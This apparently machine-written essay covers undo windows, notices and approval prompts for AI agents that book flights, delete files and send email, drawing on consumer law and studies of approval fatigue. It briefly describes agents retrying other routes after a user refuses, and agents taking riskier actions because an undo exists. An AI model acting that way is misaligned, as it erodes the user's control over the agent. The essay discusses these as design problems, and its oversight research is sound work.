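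EU buyers must acknowledge before a download starts that they will lose the right to withdraw. An agent should likewise tell the user which steps it can't undo before it takes them. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes two options for payment providers. A provider could have users approve a shop's full terms before every purchase, or treat a purchase as authorised if it meets the most important conditions, such as being refundable. Goodwin expects full approval to reduce risk more but make the product less attractive. For an agent booking a work trip, a short list of the irreversible steps at the start seems a reasonable compromise.

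Finally, EU law extends the withdrawal period by up to 12 months if the trader omits the notice. If an agent's notice bounces or stays unopened, the system could keep the saved copy until the user sees the notice, up to some limit. In the example, SharePoint's recycle bin would allow this until 7 March 2027. Nobody can extend the airline's deadline, but the provider could reimburse the user if she missed it for lack of notice. This would give the provider a good reason to make sure its notices arrive.

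### The folder, the flight and the email

| | Folder | Flight | Email to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo window | 48 hours after the user opens the notice | Until the airline's deadline | None once the host has read it |
| Prompt | A line in a daily summary, or a message if the agent deletes files | A message after booking and a reminder before the deadline | A preview before sending |
| Undo step | "Put the files back" | "Cancel the flight" | "Don't send it" |
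| Duty to restore | Return the files and keep colleagues' later edits | Refund the fare less €20, or all of it if the agent made the mistake | Nothing can restore the secret |
| Exclusions announced first | Anything outsiders may already have seen | The fee, the deadline and the risk that the fare will rise | The agent can't take the email back |
| If notice fails | Keep the copy for longer | The provider pays for the missed deadline | Don't send the email |

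The full set works for the folder. It works for the flight only within the airline's limits, so the agent should prefer a fare whose cancellation deadline falls after the user is likely to have read the notice.

A right to cancel can't help once the email has been sent, so the agent has to hold the draft before sending it, just as a US lender holds back the money from a home-secured loan.

The designer must also decide what the agent does if the user doesn't respond. The European Law Institute considers a right to object more consistent with automation than a duty to approve each contract. The same reasoning supports letting an agent send a note about landing times if the user doesn't object within ten minutes. If the draft uses a private calendar entry, the agent should not send it without approval, because a user who doesn't respond may be in a meeting.

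### How carefully people review requests

A held email still goes out if the user approves it without reading it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test Anthropic commissioned, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared in one request partway through each session. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

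The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, other developers describe the same problem. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article for the coding-agent company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak observe that people stop reading carefully after enough approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

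The wording of approval requests matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and some did so to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better explanations help. Its 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a rule set by the user. In one case, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

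| What the request displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of the summary itself is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the summary.

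These volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because they saw only a dozen requests, half of them unsafe. A real user may see one bad request among hundreds. If she opens nine in ten held emails, a delay would stop 68% of the harmful ones if she caught them at the volunteers' best rate, but only 12% at the testers' rate.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject many for being poor rather than dangerous. A plan is therefore a good place to list the irreversible steps. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on stepping in when something goes wrong, which a good undo would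 make easier.

When a user refuses an action, the agent may try another approach. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw this happen after refusing several requests, and couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. So an agent that cancels a flight at the user's request should also record that she doesn't want a replacement.

### Where the analogy is weak

Sales pressure is a weaker reason for cooling-off periods when an agent does the buying. A door-to-door salesperson profits from a sale that the buyer regrets, but an agent is supposed to serve its user, and its provider gains little from a purchase the user regrets. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that erroneous purchases are in nobody's interest, because sellers and banks can refuse an agent that causes too many returns or chargebacks. However, the protection cooling-off periods give people who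 buy goods unseen matters more with agents, since the user may know nothing about the purchase until afterwards.

The agent's interests can differ from the consumer's if a shop runs it or pays it a commission. The European Law Institute proposes that providers fully disclose such conflicts, which it considers more workable than requiring every assistant to serve only the consumer. Sales pressure is then a concern again, so a prompt to reconsider should probably come from software the shop doesn't control.

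The evidence on inertia may not carry over to decisions made by agents either. Buyers who keep a bad purchase are standing by their own decision, and a user may find it easier to reverse one an agent made. But she may also pay less attention to it, which would make her less likely to reverse it. Surveys of human buyers can't establish which effect is larger.

Agents also act far more often than people sign contracts. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed harmless tasks, their gate paused about 1.6 times per task, so a user who delegates 20 tasks a day would face about 32 requests. US law exempts small sales from its cooling-off rule. An agent could similarly list restorable changes in a daily summary and send separate messages only for costly or lasting ones.

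Users could also write standing rules, such as "never email clients without asking". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines this approach and notes that permissions users set in advance may not fit later situations. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability and user control. Such rules are therefore not yet an easy substitute for notices.

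### Side effects of an easy undo

An agent may take more risks if it knows that the user can reverse its actions. Suppose deleting a batch of old files saves the user €2, but there is a 5% chance that the batch includes something worth €100 to her. Without undo, the expected loss is €5, so the agent should keep the files. If she can undo a mistake for €1 and the agent assumes that she always will, the expected loss falls to €0.05 and deletion looks worthwhile.

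But if she notices only 30% of the losses in time, the expected loss is 0.05 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1), or about €3.52. Each deletion then costs her €1.52 on average after the €2 saving. To break even, she would have to undo about 61% of the bad deletions. The agent therefore needs to consider both whether an undo exists and how likely she is to use it. Relative reachability and POLAR's score measure only whether there is a way back, so neither would correct this error. Developers should also count an undone action as a mistake when they train or test an agent, or the agent will learn that careless actions carry no penalty.

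*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes shared systems for reversing agents' actions, warns that these systems could give users less incentive to monitor their agents. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing users with and without an undo.

An agent can also make cancellation easier by doing it for the user. In the earlier example, a €120 suitcase had an even chance of suiting the buyer. She lost €14.50 on average when she returned only 30% of bad purchases, but would have gained €10 on average by returning them all. An agent that handled every return could give her that gain if the price stayed the same.

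If every buyer had such an agent, though, the share of suitcases returned would rise from 15% to 50%. The seller loses €20 on each return, so its cost per suitcase kept would rise from about €3.50 to €20. If the seller passed on the whole increase, the price would rise to about €136.50 and the buyer's average gain would shrink to about €1.80. She would still be much better off than before, but a customer who already knew that the suitcase suited her would pay €16.50 more without any benefit.

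Sellers might respond by shortening voluntary return periods or refusing orders from agents. Goodwin expects large merchants to be able to shift the risk of disputed agent purchases to payment platforms by contract, while smaller ones have less bargaining power. The European Law Institute would bar traders from blocking consumers' assistants but allow proportionate steps against manipulative use. It is unclear whether frequent returns count as manipulative. They probably shouldn't if each return is lawful, but a shop could reasonably object to an agent that orders ten suitcases intending to keep one.

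An agent shouldn't cancel automatically just because it can. Cancelling the Lisbon ticket may lose a fare the user can't get again, so the agent should check before cancelling.

### A trial of four designs

Researchers could test these ideas by randomly assigning each of about 700 people one agent design and having the agent manage a realistic test account for four weeks. The account would contain files, a travel budget and contacts played by the researchers, so no real secrets could leak. The researchers would plant six mistakes among about 300 correct actions, two each in files, bookings and emails. Participants would lose part of a cash bonus for every mistake still in place at the end, which should make them more careful than testers with nothing at stake.

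| Design | What the agent does | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Asks before acting | The action doesn't happen |
| Delay | Announces the action and waits two hours | The action goes ahead |
| Silent undo | Acts and adds an undo button to a log | The action stands |
| Prompted undo | Acts and sends a message with an undo button | The action stands |

All four would describe each action in the same words, so that wording couldn't explain differences in the results. The main outcome would be the cost of the planted mistakes left at the end. Researchers would also count correct actions that participants blocked or reversed, because someone could avoid every mistake by refusing everything. Hossain and colleagues paired their measures for this reason, and their measures of comprehension, decision time and workload would also be useful. Other outcomes would include how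 long participants took to notice each mistake and how many tasks the agent completed.

The results for emails need to be reported separately because neither undo design can make a disclosed secret private again. For files and bookings, if participants corrected 30% of mistakes with silent undo and 40% with prompted undo, each group would need roughly 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a correlation of 0.3 between responses from the same person. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people in each group, which helps explain why the effect of their summary remained uncertain.

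The researchers could test for risk-taking by running the same agent on identical simulated tasks, mentioning an undo window in a random half of them, and counting the unnecessary deletions in each half. They could also compare how often participants checked the agent's work in the first and last weeks. The trial couldn't measure the effect on prices, because a few hundred people's returns wouldn't change what a shop charges. Measuring that effect would require comparing whole shops or countries before and after agents begin handling returns.
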